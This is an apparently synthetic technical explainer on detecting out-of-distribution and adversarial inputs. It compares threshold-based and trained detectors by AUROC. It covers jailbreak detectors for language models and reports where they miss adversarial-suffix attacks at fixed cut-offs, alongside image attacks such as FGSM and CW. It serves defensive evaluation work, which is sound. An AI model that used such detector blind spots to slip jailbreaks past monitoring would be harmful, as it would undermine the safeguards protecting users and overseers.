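# Threshold-based detectors and trained classifiers for flagging out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, compared by AUROC

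## Scores, cut-offs and what AUROC measures

Out-of-distribution detection and adversarial-input detection both aim to identify inputs that a machine learning model will probably handle badly. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises certain types of skin lesion but, in a clinic, receives a picture of another skin condition or of skin with no lesion. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered or written to make a model err or misbehave. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) mentions handwritten digits with changes so slight that people barely notice them, which could make a classifier misread the amount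 on a bank check. For language models, the adversarial input is often a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model produces content it would otherwise refuse to produce.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) and adversarial inputs are both called "unusual inputs" here, and all other inputs are "normal". A model's own confidence is a poor warning sign of unusual inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it rated most likely. Engineers therefore add a detector, a separate check that flags suspicious inputs. Researchers compare detectors mainly by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues reviewed the metrics in use and found no paper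 on OOD detection that omitted it.

### Two ways to make a score

A threshold-based detector computes a score by a fixed rule that its designers fit to normal data only. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, write the procedure in two steps. Take an input x and compute a confidence score q(x) from a classifier that already exists. Then compare q(x) with a cut-off δ:

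g(x) = 1 if q(x) ≥ δ, and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

Here 1 stands for normal and 0 for unusual. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, q(x) is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class, which tends to be lower on unusual inputs than on normal ones. Detectors are easier to think about if a high score means an unusual input, so let s(x) = −q(x) and τ = −δ. The detector then flags x whenever s(x) > τ. The underlying classifier was trained to tell one digit from another, without any inputs labelled "unusual".

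A trained detector is a binary classifier fitted to labelled examples of both normal and unusual inputs. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) built a simple one for jailbreaks. This "linear probe" is a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations, fitted to 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts.

The names "threshold-based detector" and "trained classifier" are a little misleading, because a trained classifier has a threshold too. Logistic regression, for example, outputs a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to pick a cut-off to turn it into a yes or no. Software often defaults to 0.5, which has no special standing if false alarms are a serious problem. The two kinds differ in how they produce the score and in whether they need examples of unusual inputs to do so, but the same tools can evaluate both. In theory, the best possible score is the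 ratio of the two input densities, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains, but in practice nobody knows either density.

The distinction between threshold-based detectors and trained classifiers is less clear in published experiments than in theory. Lee and colleagues ran threshold-based detectors on their classifiers, but they tuned the training settings on 1,000 images from each outlier dataset. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) said in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that their own results were not directly comparable because they had not done this tuning.

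### Eight inputs and sixteen pairs

Suppose a detector scores four normal inputs at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and four unusual inputs at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With the cut-off at 0.45 it flags three of the four unusual inputs, and also the normal one at 0.6. The true-positive rate (TPR), the share of unusual inputs that the detector flags, is 0.75. The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of normal inputs that it flags, is 0.25. Other cut-offs give other pairs of rates:

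| Cut-off | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

Each row gives one point on a graph, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. Joining the points gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. In this example, the curve moves right by 0.25 for each of the four normal inputs, at heights of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) = 0.8125.

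The same AUROC can be calculated without the curve. Pairing every unusual input with every normal one gives 16 pairs, and AUROC is the fraction in which the unusual input has the higher score. The unusual input at 0.3 scores higher than two normal inputs, the one at 0.5 scores higher than three, and those at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher than all four. That is 13 pairs of 16, or 0.81. AUROC is therefore the probability that a random unusual input gets a higher score than a random normal one. Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed this for diseased and non-diseased subjects in medical diagnosis in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, and noted that statisticians already knew the quantity as the Wilcoxon statistic. A pair with equal scores counts as one half, which *In or Out?* (2023) includes explicitly in its definition. If the unusual input at 0.5 had instead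 scored 0.4, the same as a normal one, the count would have been 12.5 of 16, or 0.78.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by 1,000 would not change it. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier could therefore detect noise despite being so overconfident about it. Its confidence averaged 91% on noise but was higher than that on most real digits, and the AUROC was 90%.

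An AUROC of 0.5 means that an unusual input scores higher than a normal one half of the time, as it would if the scores were random. A detector with this AUROC is nearly always useless. However, if half of the unusual inputs scored above all the normal ones and half scored below, the AUROC would still be 0.5, but two cut-offs, one on each side of the normal scores, would perfectly separate the unusual inputs from the normal ones.

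An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector scores normal inputs above the ones it should flag more often than not. Tehabsim and colleagues found an extreme case with HiddenDetect, a detector that works from a language model's hidden states. Against SAA, a family of jailbreaks that append an adversarial suffix to a harmful request, its AUROC on the Llama-3 model was 0.090, so a benign prompt outscored an attack in about 91% of pairs. Flipping the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.910, but an engineer would have to know in advance that the attacks would be SAA. Over all twelve jailbreak families in the experiment, the same flip would lower the mean AUROC from 0.591 to 0.409.

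### What a single cut-off does

AUROC evaluates a detector's scores across every cut-off, including ones no operator would choose, such as one that flags half of all normal traffic. It does not measure how the detector performs at a particular cut-off. The usual measure for that is the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of unusual inputs the detector catches when it wrongly flags a set share of normal inputs, such as 5%.

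A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a given cut-off. Tehabsim and colleagues also ran MTK, which compares a prompt's internal representations with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. Against SAA on the Llama-2 model, its AUROC was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of the attacks at the cut-off for a 5% FPR. An AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of benign prompts outscore an attack, and most of the SAA prompts scored in a narrow range just below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off enough to raise the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% allowed MTK to catch every attack. MTK therefore detects SAA very well if a team can accept an FPR of 8%, but it is nearly useless at 5%.

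Results are somewhat better on ordinary images than on SAA prompts, which are unusually alike because the released ones all make the same underlying request and vary mainly in the suffix. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They fixed each cut-off so that 5% of normal images raised a false alarm. On Tiny ImageNet, another collection of photographs, ODIN had an AUROC of 99.11% and missed 4.3% of the outliers. SNGP's AUROC was less than two points lower, at 97.38%, but it missed more than three times as many outliers, at 14.1%. On SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, ODIN had an AUROC of 89.9% and missed 50.9% of the outliers.

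A perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one cut-off separates the evaluation data without error. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrate this with simulated detectors that all reach 100%. One leaves a wide gap between the scores of normal and unusual inputs, while in another the two groups almost touch, so a slightly misplaced cut-off causes many errors.

AUROC also does not depend on how rare unusual inputs are, because every pair it compares contains one normal and one unusual input. Hendrycks and Gimpel see this as partly an advantage over accuracy, which can reward a detector for doing nothing. If one input in a hundred is unusual, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. But they also warn that AUROC is not ideal when the two classes differ greatly in frequency. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% raises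 roughly sixty false alarms for every attack it catches.

### Which class counts as positive

The function g(x) above assigns label 1 to normal inputs. Many papers likewise treat the normal class as positive, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (May 2026). Others, including Hendrycks and colleagues and Paplhám and colleagues, treat the OOD class as positive. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that cite one another switch between the two definitions without saying so. From here on, the positive class is always the unusual one, whichever convention a paper used, and a false positive is a normal input that the detector flags.

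AUROC is the same whichever class is labelled positive, provided that the score changes sign along with the labels, because the same pairs of inputs are ordered correctly either way. Hendrycks and Gimpel express this as P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), where S is the score of an input from one class and E the score of an input from the other.

"FPR at 95% TPR", which many OOD papers report next to AUROC, does change with the choice of positive class. If unusual inputs are the positive class, it is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the cut-off is low enough to catch 95% of the unusual ones. If normal inputs are the positive class, it is the share of unusual inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the normal ones. For the eight inputs above, both definitions give 50% (with four inputs in each class, "95%" has to mean all four). If the unusual input at 0.3 scored 0.05 instead, the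 two figures would differ. To catch all four unusual inputs, the detector would have to flag every normal one, giving 100%. To accept all four normal inputs, it would have to accept two unusual ones, giving 50%. AUROC would be 11/16 whichever class was positive.

If a paper treats normal inputs as the positive class and reports an FPR of 20% at 95% TPR, its detector catches 80% of unusual inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. The figure can't be converted this way when unusual inputs are the positive class, because it then describes a different point on the ROC curve.

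The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how common the positive class is, because precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the confidence scores of a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to separate newspaper text from tweets. The AUROC was 80%. The AUPR was 98% with newspaper text as the positive class, where random scores would have reached 92%, and 41% with tweets as the positive class, where random scores would have reached 7.7%.

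### Reference, calibration and evaluation data

Building and testing a detector takes data in three roles, which the linear probe of Tehabsim and colleagues illustrates. The reference set is the data used to derive the score. For the probe, this is the 1,600 labelled prompts, with the benign half drawn from instruction collections such as Dolly. A threshold-based detector's reference set contains only normal inputs, and some scores need no reference set.

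The cut-off is set using a calibration set of normal inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues choose an acceptable false-positive rate α and place the cut-off at the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration scores. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 prompts, the cut-off is the score that 50 of them exceed. In one version of the experiment, they calibrated on about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat, a set of messages that real users sent to a chatbot.

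The evaluation set is the data used to test the finished detector. It consists of another 500 ToxicChat prompts, none of them in the calibration set, and attacks from the twelve jailbreak families. On Llama-2, the probe flagged 4.0% of those benign prompts and 70.5% of the attacks (the mean over families), with a mean AUROC of 0.950.

Changing only the calibration set moves the cut-off but not the scores, so AUROC stays the same. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated the same probe on 200 Dolly prompts, it flagged 95.4% of the attacks, but also 19.8% of the ToxicChat prompts, about four times the budget. Changing the reference set can alter the scores, and then both AUROC and the cut-off may shift.

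The unusual inputs in the evaluation set should also play no part in choosing the cut-off. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to the common practice of setting a separate cut-off for each outlier dataset in a benchmark, since a deployed detector has one cut-off and its operator does not know which outliers will arrive. If the aim is to test how a detector handles something new, its designers should not use these inputs to develop the score either. A held-out-source test therefore uses a dataset or attack source that contributed no examples to the detector's development. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) uses half of its data for training, a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing, and holds out one of eleven attack sources in each run.

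Such tests are hardest on trained detectors, because their scores depend on which unusual inputs are in the reference set. The probe separated the reference prompts well in cross-validation, where it was trained on four fifths of them and ranked the rest. The reference set contained no SAA attacks. On SAA attacks against Llama-2, the probe had an AUROC of 0.882 but caught 0.2% of them at the 5% cut-off from ToxicChat.

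## The Mahalanobis detector: a fixed score with trained weights

An image classifier computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The 2016 baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel uses the largest probability, called the maximum softmax probability. They explain that classifiers can be highly confident on images unlike their training data because softmax uses the exponential function, so a small increase in one logit can raise its probability a lot. The baseline still separated normal images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes instead of ten. It can do worse when the outliers resemble the normal data. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the AUROC against printed characters was 85%.

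ODIN uses the same score with two modifications. It divides each logit zᵢ(x) by a temperature T before applying softmax:

Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(zᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x)/T)

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* uses T = 1000 in its main example, which makes all the probabilities almost equal. The largest probability then depends almost linearly on the gap between the top logit and the average logit. ODIN also shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the largest probability. Attackers do the reverse to lower a classifier's confidence in the right answer. ODIN's shift tends to raise the scores of normal images more than those of outliers, which widens the gap between the two groups.

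How much ODIN helps depends on the network. On a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC against downsized Tiny ImageNet pictures from 70.4% to 90.7%. On a wide ResNet (also convolutional) trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC against the same pictures from 91.0% to 92.1%.

ODIN's designers tuned T and ε on 1,000 held-out images from each outlier dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this produces a separate ε for every outlier dataset in the benchmark. ODIN's designers thought the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant". OD-test later examined this claim by tuning on one outlier set and testing on another.

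### Distance to the nearest class

The baseline and ODIN both use the classifier's output. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee et al., 2018) instead uses the layer just before the logits, which turns an image x into a list of numbers, its features h(x).

For each class c, they average the features of all training images in that class, which gives a class mean μ_c. They then subtract from every training image's features the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix V from what is left. V describes how widely images scatter around their class mean in each direction, and all classes share it. With a high score meaning an unusual input, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

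s(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The V⁻¹ in the middle makes this different from ordinary (Euclidean) distance, which weights all directions equally. Suppose normal images scatter around their class mean with a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. Being 2 units off in the first direction adds 2²/4 = 1 to an image's score, while being 2 units off in the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

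Lee and colleagues justify sharing one covariance matrix with Gaussian discriminant analysis. If each class's features were Gaussian with their own mean and a common covariance, Bayes' rule would give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. From this, they infer that a softmax classifier's features might follow such distributions. The inference isn't strictly valid, because other distributions can lead to the same form, but they also checked how well the Mahalanobis distance classifies images. Assigning each CIFAR-10 test image to its nearest class by this distance was 94.13% accurate on a ResNet, against 93.61% for softmax. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the distance was less accurate than softmax, at 74.01% against 77.64%.

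So far this is a threshold-based detector in the full sense, with the classifier's own training data as its reference set.

### Where the rule becomes a trained detector

Input pre-processing works as in ODIN, except that the pixel shift now brings the image closer to its nearest class:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x))

Lee and colleagues also compute a distance at the end of every block of the network, with separate class means and a separate covariance matrix each time. Earlier layers are sometimes better than the last one. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 this was so for Tiny ImageNet and for LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The final score is a weighted sum over the layers ℓ:

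s_total(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ · s_ℓ(x̂)

A logistic regression trained on labelled normal and unusual images sets the weights α_ℓ, and it can give a weight near zero to a layer that doesn't help. The full method is therefore better described as a small trained detector whose inputs are fixed scores, though Lee and colleagues call it "threshold-based".

For tuning they used 1,000 images from each side, normal and unusual, and the unusual ones came from the same dataset that they tested on. This is how each step performed on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's house numbers as the outliers:

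| Detector | AUROC (%) | SVHN images caught at 5% FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.88 | 32.47 |
| ODIN | 96.65 | 86.55 |
| Distance at the last layer | 93.92 | 54.51 |
| Distance with pre-processing | 98.30 | 92.26 |
| Distance with all layers | 98.37 | 91.45 |
| Full method | 99.14 | 96.42 |

The bare distance does worse than ODIN here, by nearly three points of AUROC and by 32 points in the share of outliers caught. Adding pre-processing alone puts it ahead of ODIN. Adding the trained layer weights as well raises AUROC by only 0.84 points, though it also cuts the share of missed SVHN images from 7.7% to 3.6%. Most of the improvement over the bare distance therefore comes from pre-processing, which has a single tuned parameter, ε. But ε, like ODIN's two parameters, was chosen using SVHN images. Only the baseline and the bare distance use no information about the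 outliers they are tested on.

### What the distance picks up

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted the Gaussian justification. A softmax classifier compares images largely by the angle of their features, so each class tends to spread outwards from the centre in its own direction. Classes that spread in different directions don't share a covariance matrix.

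To find out which feature directions the score depended on, they split the 512 directions of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into two groups. The nine directions in which normal images vary most account for about 70% of the variance. A classifier restricted to these nine kept the full accuracy of 94.1%, while one restricted to the other 503 reached only 20.5%. But the distance detected SVHN better in the other 503, with an AUROC of 94.05%, compared with 88.09% in the nine and 93.92% in all 512.

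Kamoi and Kobayashi also dropped the classes and measured the distance to a single overall mean. The AUROC was again 93.92%. The Mahalanobis score therefore seems to depend little on how well an image fits a class. It is sensitive to deviations in directions that the classifier barely uses and in which normal images hardly vary, because dividing by a small variance magnifies these deviations.

This also means that ODIN and the distance use different information, and the logistic regression can combine them by taking ODIN's score as another input.

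### Four attacks, then training on only one

Lee and colleagues ran the detector on adversarial images from four attacks, a small sample of those that exist for image classifiers:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in smaller steps.
- DeepFool searches for the closest image that the classifier labels differently.
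- CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, solves an optimisation problem that weighs the size of the change against its effect on the classifier.

On the ResNet for CIFAR-10, FGSM reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 24.0%, and each of the other attacks reduced it to below 1%.

The logistic regression was trained on a random 10% of the test samples, and AUROC was measured on the remaining 90%. The training portion also contained images with random noise, labeled as normal so that the detector would not learn to flag every disturbance.

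They compared the Mahalanobis detector with two others that also feed scores to a logistic regression. One combined the maximum softmax probability with kernel density, which measures how crowded the training images of the predicted class are around the input's features. The other used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 2², and doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by 2³, so the exponent gives the dimension. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate this exponent from the distances r₁ to r_k between an input's features and those of its k nearest neighbours in a batch of normal images:

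LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

They reason that normal images lie roughly on a low-dimensional surface, while an adversarial change can push an image off that surface in any of many directions. The neighbourhood of an adversarial image should therefore look higher-dimensional. In an illustration by Ma and colleagues, a normal point had an LID of 1.53 and an adversarial point had an LID of 4.36, although both had a kernel density of 0.92.

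When the training and test attacks were the same, the Mahalanobis detector beat LID in 23 of 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. On CW images for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 95.84%, against 82.23% for LID and 55.93% for kernel density with softmax probability.

Lee and colleagues then ran a held-out-source test, training the regression on FGSM images only and testing it on the other three attacks. Each cell in the table gives two AUROCs (%), the first for a detector trained on the attack being tested and the second for one trained on FGSM.

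| Network and normal data | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.78 → 99.51 | 83.41 → 83.42 | 87.31 → 87.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.17 → 98.27 | 77.57 → 75.63 | 87.05 → 86.20 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 99.28 → 99.12 | 95.10 → 93.47 | 97.03 → 96.95 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.57 → 98.91 | 91.57 → 78.06 | 95.84 → 93.90 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 96.90 → 96.38 | 85.26 → 81.95 | 91.77 → 90.96 |
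| ResNet, SVHN | 97.15 → 95.39 | 95.73 → 72.20 | 92.15 → 86.73 |

The mean loss over the six networks is 0.7 points on BIM, 1.4 on CW and 7.3 on DeepFool. The small loss on BIM is the least surprising, since BIM applies FGSM repeatedly. Most of the DeepFool loss comes from two ResNets, which lost 13.5 and 23.5 points. Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the experiment and found similar drops, from 91.4% to 80.6% and from 95.7% to 73.9%. A small loss doesn't always mean good detection, since the DenseNet for CIFAR-100 lost only two points on DeepFool but started from an AUROC of just 77.57%.

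The class means and covariance matrices are the same on both sides of each arrow. Only the layer weights and ε differ, so the loss in AUROC comes from using settings chosen for FGSM on another attack.

Over the same eighteen comparisons, the mean loss was 3.1 points for the Mahalanobis detector, 11.2 for LID and 15.5 for kernel density with softmax probability. This last detector also had the worst single failure, with its AUROC falling from 96.80% to 3.10% on BIM images for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The regression had probably learned from FGSM images that low confidence indicates an attack, but BIM tends to leave a classifier very confident in its wrong answer.

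These were very good results for 2018, and Ma and colleagues had suggested that a detector trained on a simple attack could catch more complex ones. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective against adversarial images generated using a different network from the one under attack.

None of the four attacks tries to evade the detector. In a supplementary experiment, Lee and colleagues generated images that directly minimise the Mahalanobis distance, and their detector still separated these from normal images better than its competitors did. But the generated images looked like random noise, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the detector would handle an attacker who wants to disguise a particular photograph.

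### Tuning on the wrong outliers

An engineer building an OOD detector will rarely have 1,000 examples of the outliers it will face. Lee and colleagues therefore also tuned theirs without OOD images, using only normal images and FGSM versions of them. This lowered the mean AUROC from 98.9% to 95.9% across eighteen combinations of two network designs, three training datasets and three outlier datasets per training dataset.

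The loss was under one point in twelve of the eighteen pairs. Three quarters of the total loss came from one network, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. At a 5% FPR, this network's detector caught 91.9% of SVHN images when tuned with SVHN images, but 41.9% when tuned with FGSM images instead.

Kamoi and Kobayashi tried a different substitute. They tuned the detector on one outlier dataset and tested it on the others. For the same ResNet, the AUROCs (%) from the two papers line up as follows:

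| Outliers in the test | Softmax baseline, no tuning | Tuned on the same outliers | Tuned on FGSM | Tuned on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.5 | 98.4 | 84.4 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.2 | 98.2 | 87.9 | 58.4 |
| LSUN | 75.8 | 98.2 | 82.3 | 43.4 |

When tuned on SVHN, a detector that had looked almost perfect scored well below the simple baseline from 2016, and on LSUN it did worse than chance. FGSM images were a much better substitute tuning set than SVHN, even though they aren't OOD images in the usual sense.

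The drop in AUROC depends heavily on which outliers are used for tuning and which for testing. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on SVHN gave an AUROC of 68.8% against LSUN. Tuning on Tiny ImageNet, which like LSUN consists of downsized photographs, gave 97.9% against LSUN and 91.6% against SVHN. For networks trained on SVHN and tuned on CIFAR-10, switching to unseen outliers lowered AUROC by at most 0.2 points.

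The trained layer weights can't explain all of these losses, because ODIN has none and its performance also fell. ODIN is a fixed rule, but selecting its two numbers with the help of unusual inputs is enough to tie it to those inputs. When Lee and colleagues tuned it on FGSM images, its mean loss over the eighteen pairs was 2.7 points, close to the Mahalanobis detector's 3.0. The choice of tuning outliers clearly mattered when Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned ODIN on SVHN for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC fell from 87.6% to 57.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 85.6% to 51.7% on LSUN.

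Lee and colleagues remark that their detector, tuned on FGSM images, even outperforms ODIN tuned on the true outliers. In their results, it does so in thirteen of the eighteen pairs and ties in one. ODIN does better in the other four, three of which have SVHN as the outliers.

### Aware and unaware modes

In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) name two ways of fitting this detector. In the "aware" mode, the regression trains on samples from the same outlier dataset or attack used in the test, while in the "unaware" mode it trains on samples from other datasets or attacks. They regard the aware mode as an upper bound and the unaware mode as the realistic case. The 99.14% from 2018 is an aware-mode result.

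They used the detector as a comparison for a method of their own, on two networks fine-tuned for CIFAR-100: VGG16, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The outliers were SVHN and Places365, a collection of photographs of places. PGD, projected gradient descent, took the place of FGSM among the attacks. In unaware mode, the regression trained on the other outlier dataset or on the other three attacks. The AUROCs (%) were:

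| Unusual inputs | VGG16, aware | VGG16, unaware | ViT-B/16, aware | ViT-B/16, unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 3 |
| SVHN | 88 | 82 | 95 | 51 |
| BIM | 78 | 70 | 86 | 83 |
| CW | 65 | 54 | 60 | 57 |
| DeepFool | 94 | 87 | 98 | 97 |
| PGD | 92 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

The losses on attacks are moderate, averaging 7 points for VGG16 and just under 2 for ViT-B/16. Training on three attacks probably helps, since at least one of them is likely to resemble the fourth (BIM and PGD both take repeated gradient steps).

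The OOD results vary far more. In unaware mode, performance on Places365 did not drop on VGG16 but fell sharply on ViT-B/16, so Capelli and colleagues' statement that it greatly degrades is true only of ViT-B/16. With weights fitted to house numbers, the ViT-B/16 detector ranked nearly every Places365 image as more normal than a CIFAR-100 image.

They also tested the bare distance at the last layer, without the regression. On ViT-B/16 it reached 97% against Places365 and 90% against SVHN, so the trained weights had made a good score worse than chance. On VGG16 the bare distance reached only 69% and 45%, and even the unaware ensemble did far better. Whether to use the trained weights depends on the network, and an engineer with no sample of the outliers to come has no direct way to tell which choice is better.

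The aware mode is an upper bound only for this detector, and others can exceed it. Against CW on VGG16, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 96%, while the aware Mahalanobis detector had 65%. The CW attack in this experiment stopped as soon as the wrong class was slightly ahead, which left the classifier unsure. BIM leaves the classifier confident, and the maximum softmax probability scored 51% against it, no better than guessing. In 2018 the Mahalanobis detector had reached almost 92% against CW on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 65%, because the networks and attack settings differ, but the detector did not keep its earlier lead on CW in this experiment. The full detector is also slow because it has to compute gradients for every image. It added about 25 times the network's own running time on VGG16 and 47 times on ViT-B/16.

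## OD-test: choosing the detector on one outlier set and testing on another

A detector tuned on one set of outliers may fail on another, as ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector did. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed a protocol called OD-test to measure this. Instead of the usual two datasets, one normal and one of outliers, it needs three:

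- The source set supplies the normal images, in separate training, validation and test portions.
- The validation outliers are the unusual images on which the method fits its cut-off or its classifier.
- The target outliers appear only in the final test.

Shafaei and colleagues ran this test on seven image collections and two kinds of random noise, using every compatible combination and averaging the accuracies. The images range in size from 784 numbers for MNIST's handwritten digits to 27,648 for STL10's photographs.

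### One triplet, step by step

Take CIFAR-10 as the source set, MNIST as the validation outliers and CIFAR-100 as the target outliers. For the maximum softmax probability, the procedure is:

1. Train an image classifier on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images.
2. Score another 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and the MNIST digits, and choose the cut-off τ that best separates the two groups.
3. Keep τ, and use it to label a further 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and the CIFAR-100 images as normal or unusual.

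The digits influence only the threshold τ, but they can still lead to a bad choice of it. If their scores are far from those of the normal images, many values of τ separate the two groups equally well, and some of those values would fail to flag most of CIFAR-100.

The full binary classifier learns its score instead of using a fixed one. Shafaei and colleagues took the same network designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained the whole network to output 0 for the source images and 1 for the validation outliers. Their VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 takes up 160 MB, or roughly 40 million weights at four bytes each, and the validation outliers influence all of them. Such a network usually separates its two training datasets almost perfectly after a few passes through the data. If those datasets are CIFAR-10 and MNIST, it could do this just by checking for colour,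 because CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs and MNIST of grey digits. It would then accept CIFAR-100, which is also in colour, as normal.

### Ten thousand runs

There were 46 compatible pairs of a source set and an outlier set, and 308 compatible triplets. With 34 variants of the methods, this made 10,472 runs of OD-test. The measure was accuracy with the two classes weighted equally:

balanced accuracy = ½ (TPR + 1 − FPR)

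A detector that never flags anything therefore gets 50%, as does one that guesses.

The binary classifier was nearly perfect in the two-dataset test, but its average accuracy in OD-test was 68% with both VGG and ResNet. It probably still recognised almost all normal test images, because these came from the same collection as its training images. If so, 68% accuracy means it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

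ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy on them was below 80%, and the methods overall ranged from 60% to 78%. Part of the difficulty is the variety of the normal data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and number of images, but most methods did much worse when the source set had 100 classes instead of ten.

Some simple methods did surprisingly well. One, which measured the distance from an image's raw pixels to the closest training image, beat the softmax cut-off on average in both kinds of test. PixelCNN++, a generative model that estimates how probable an image is, sometimes did worse than guessing. A more accurate image classifier didn't always make a better detector. ResNet classified images more accurately than VGG, but the softmax cut-off and ODIN both worked better on VGG.

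Shafaei and colleagues concluded that the two-dataset test most overrates the methods with the most freedom to fit the validation outliers. They call this overfitting, although the term usually describes a classifier that has memorised its training images and fails on new images of the same kind. The binary classifier worked well on new images from its two datasets, but the boundary it learned between them may not separate the normal images from other kinds of outliers.

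### Is freedom the problem?

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, repeated the comparison with AUROC and varied the detector's freedom in steps. They fitted detectors to the features of 11 ImageNet classifiers and 6 designs of CIFAR-100 classifier. In the "reported" condition, a detector learned from one half of an outlier dataset and took its test on the other half. In the "held-out" condition, it learned from the benchmark's other outlier datasets instead. Some of their detectors saw only class-blind summaries of an image, such as its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class without the name of that class. The AUROCs (%) were:

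| What the detector fits to outliers | Fitted numbers | ImageNet, reported → held out | CIFAR-100, reported → held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 89.13 → 89.13 | 80.84 → 80.84 |
| One constant in a fixed formula | 1 | 89.91 → 89.39 | 82.28 → 80.75 |
| Linear rule on 13 class-blind summaries | 13 | 92.09 → 90.15 | 85.23 → 80.42 |
| Neural network on the same summaries | about 140,000 | 93.37 → 89.84 | 87.62 → 79.77 |
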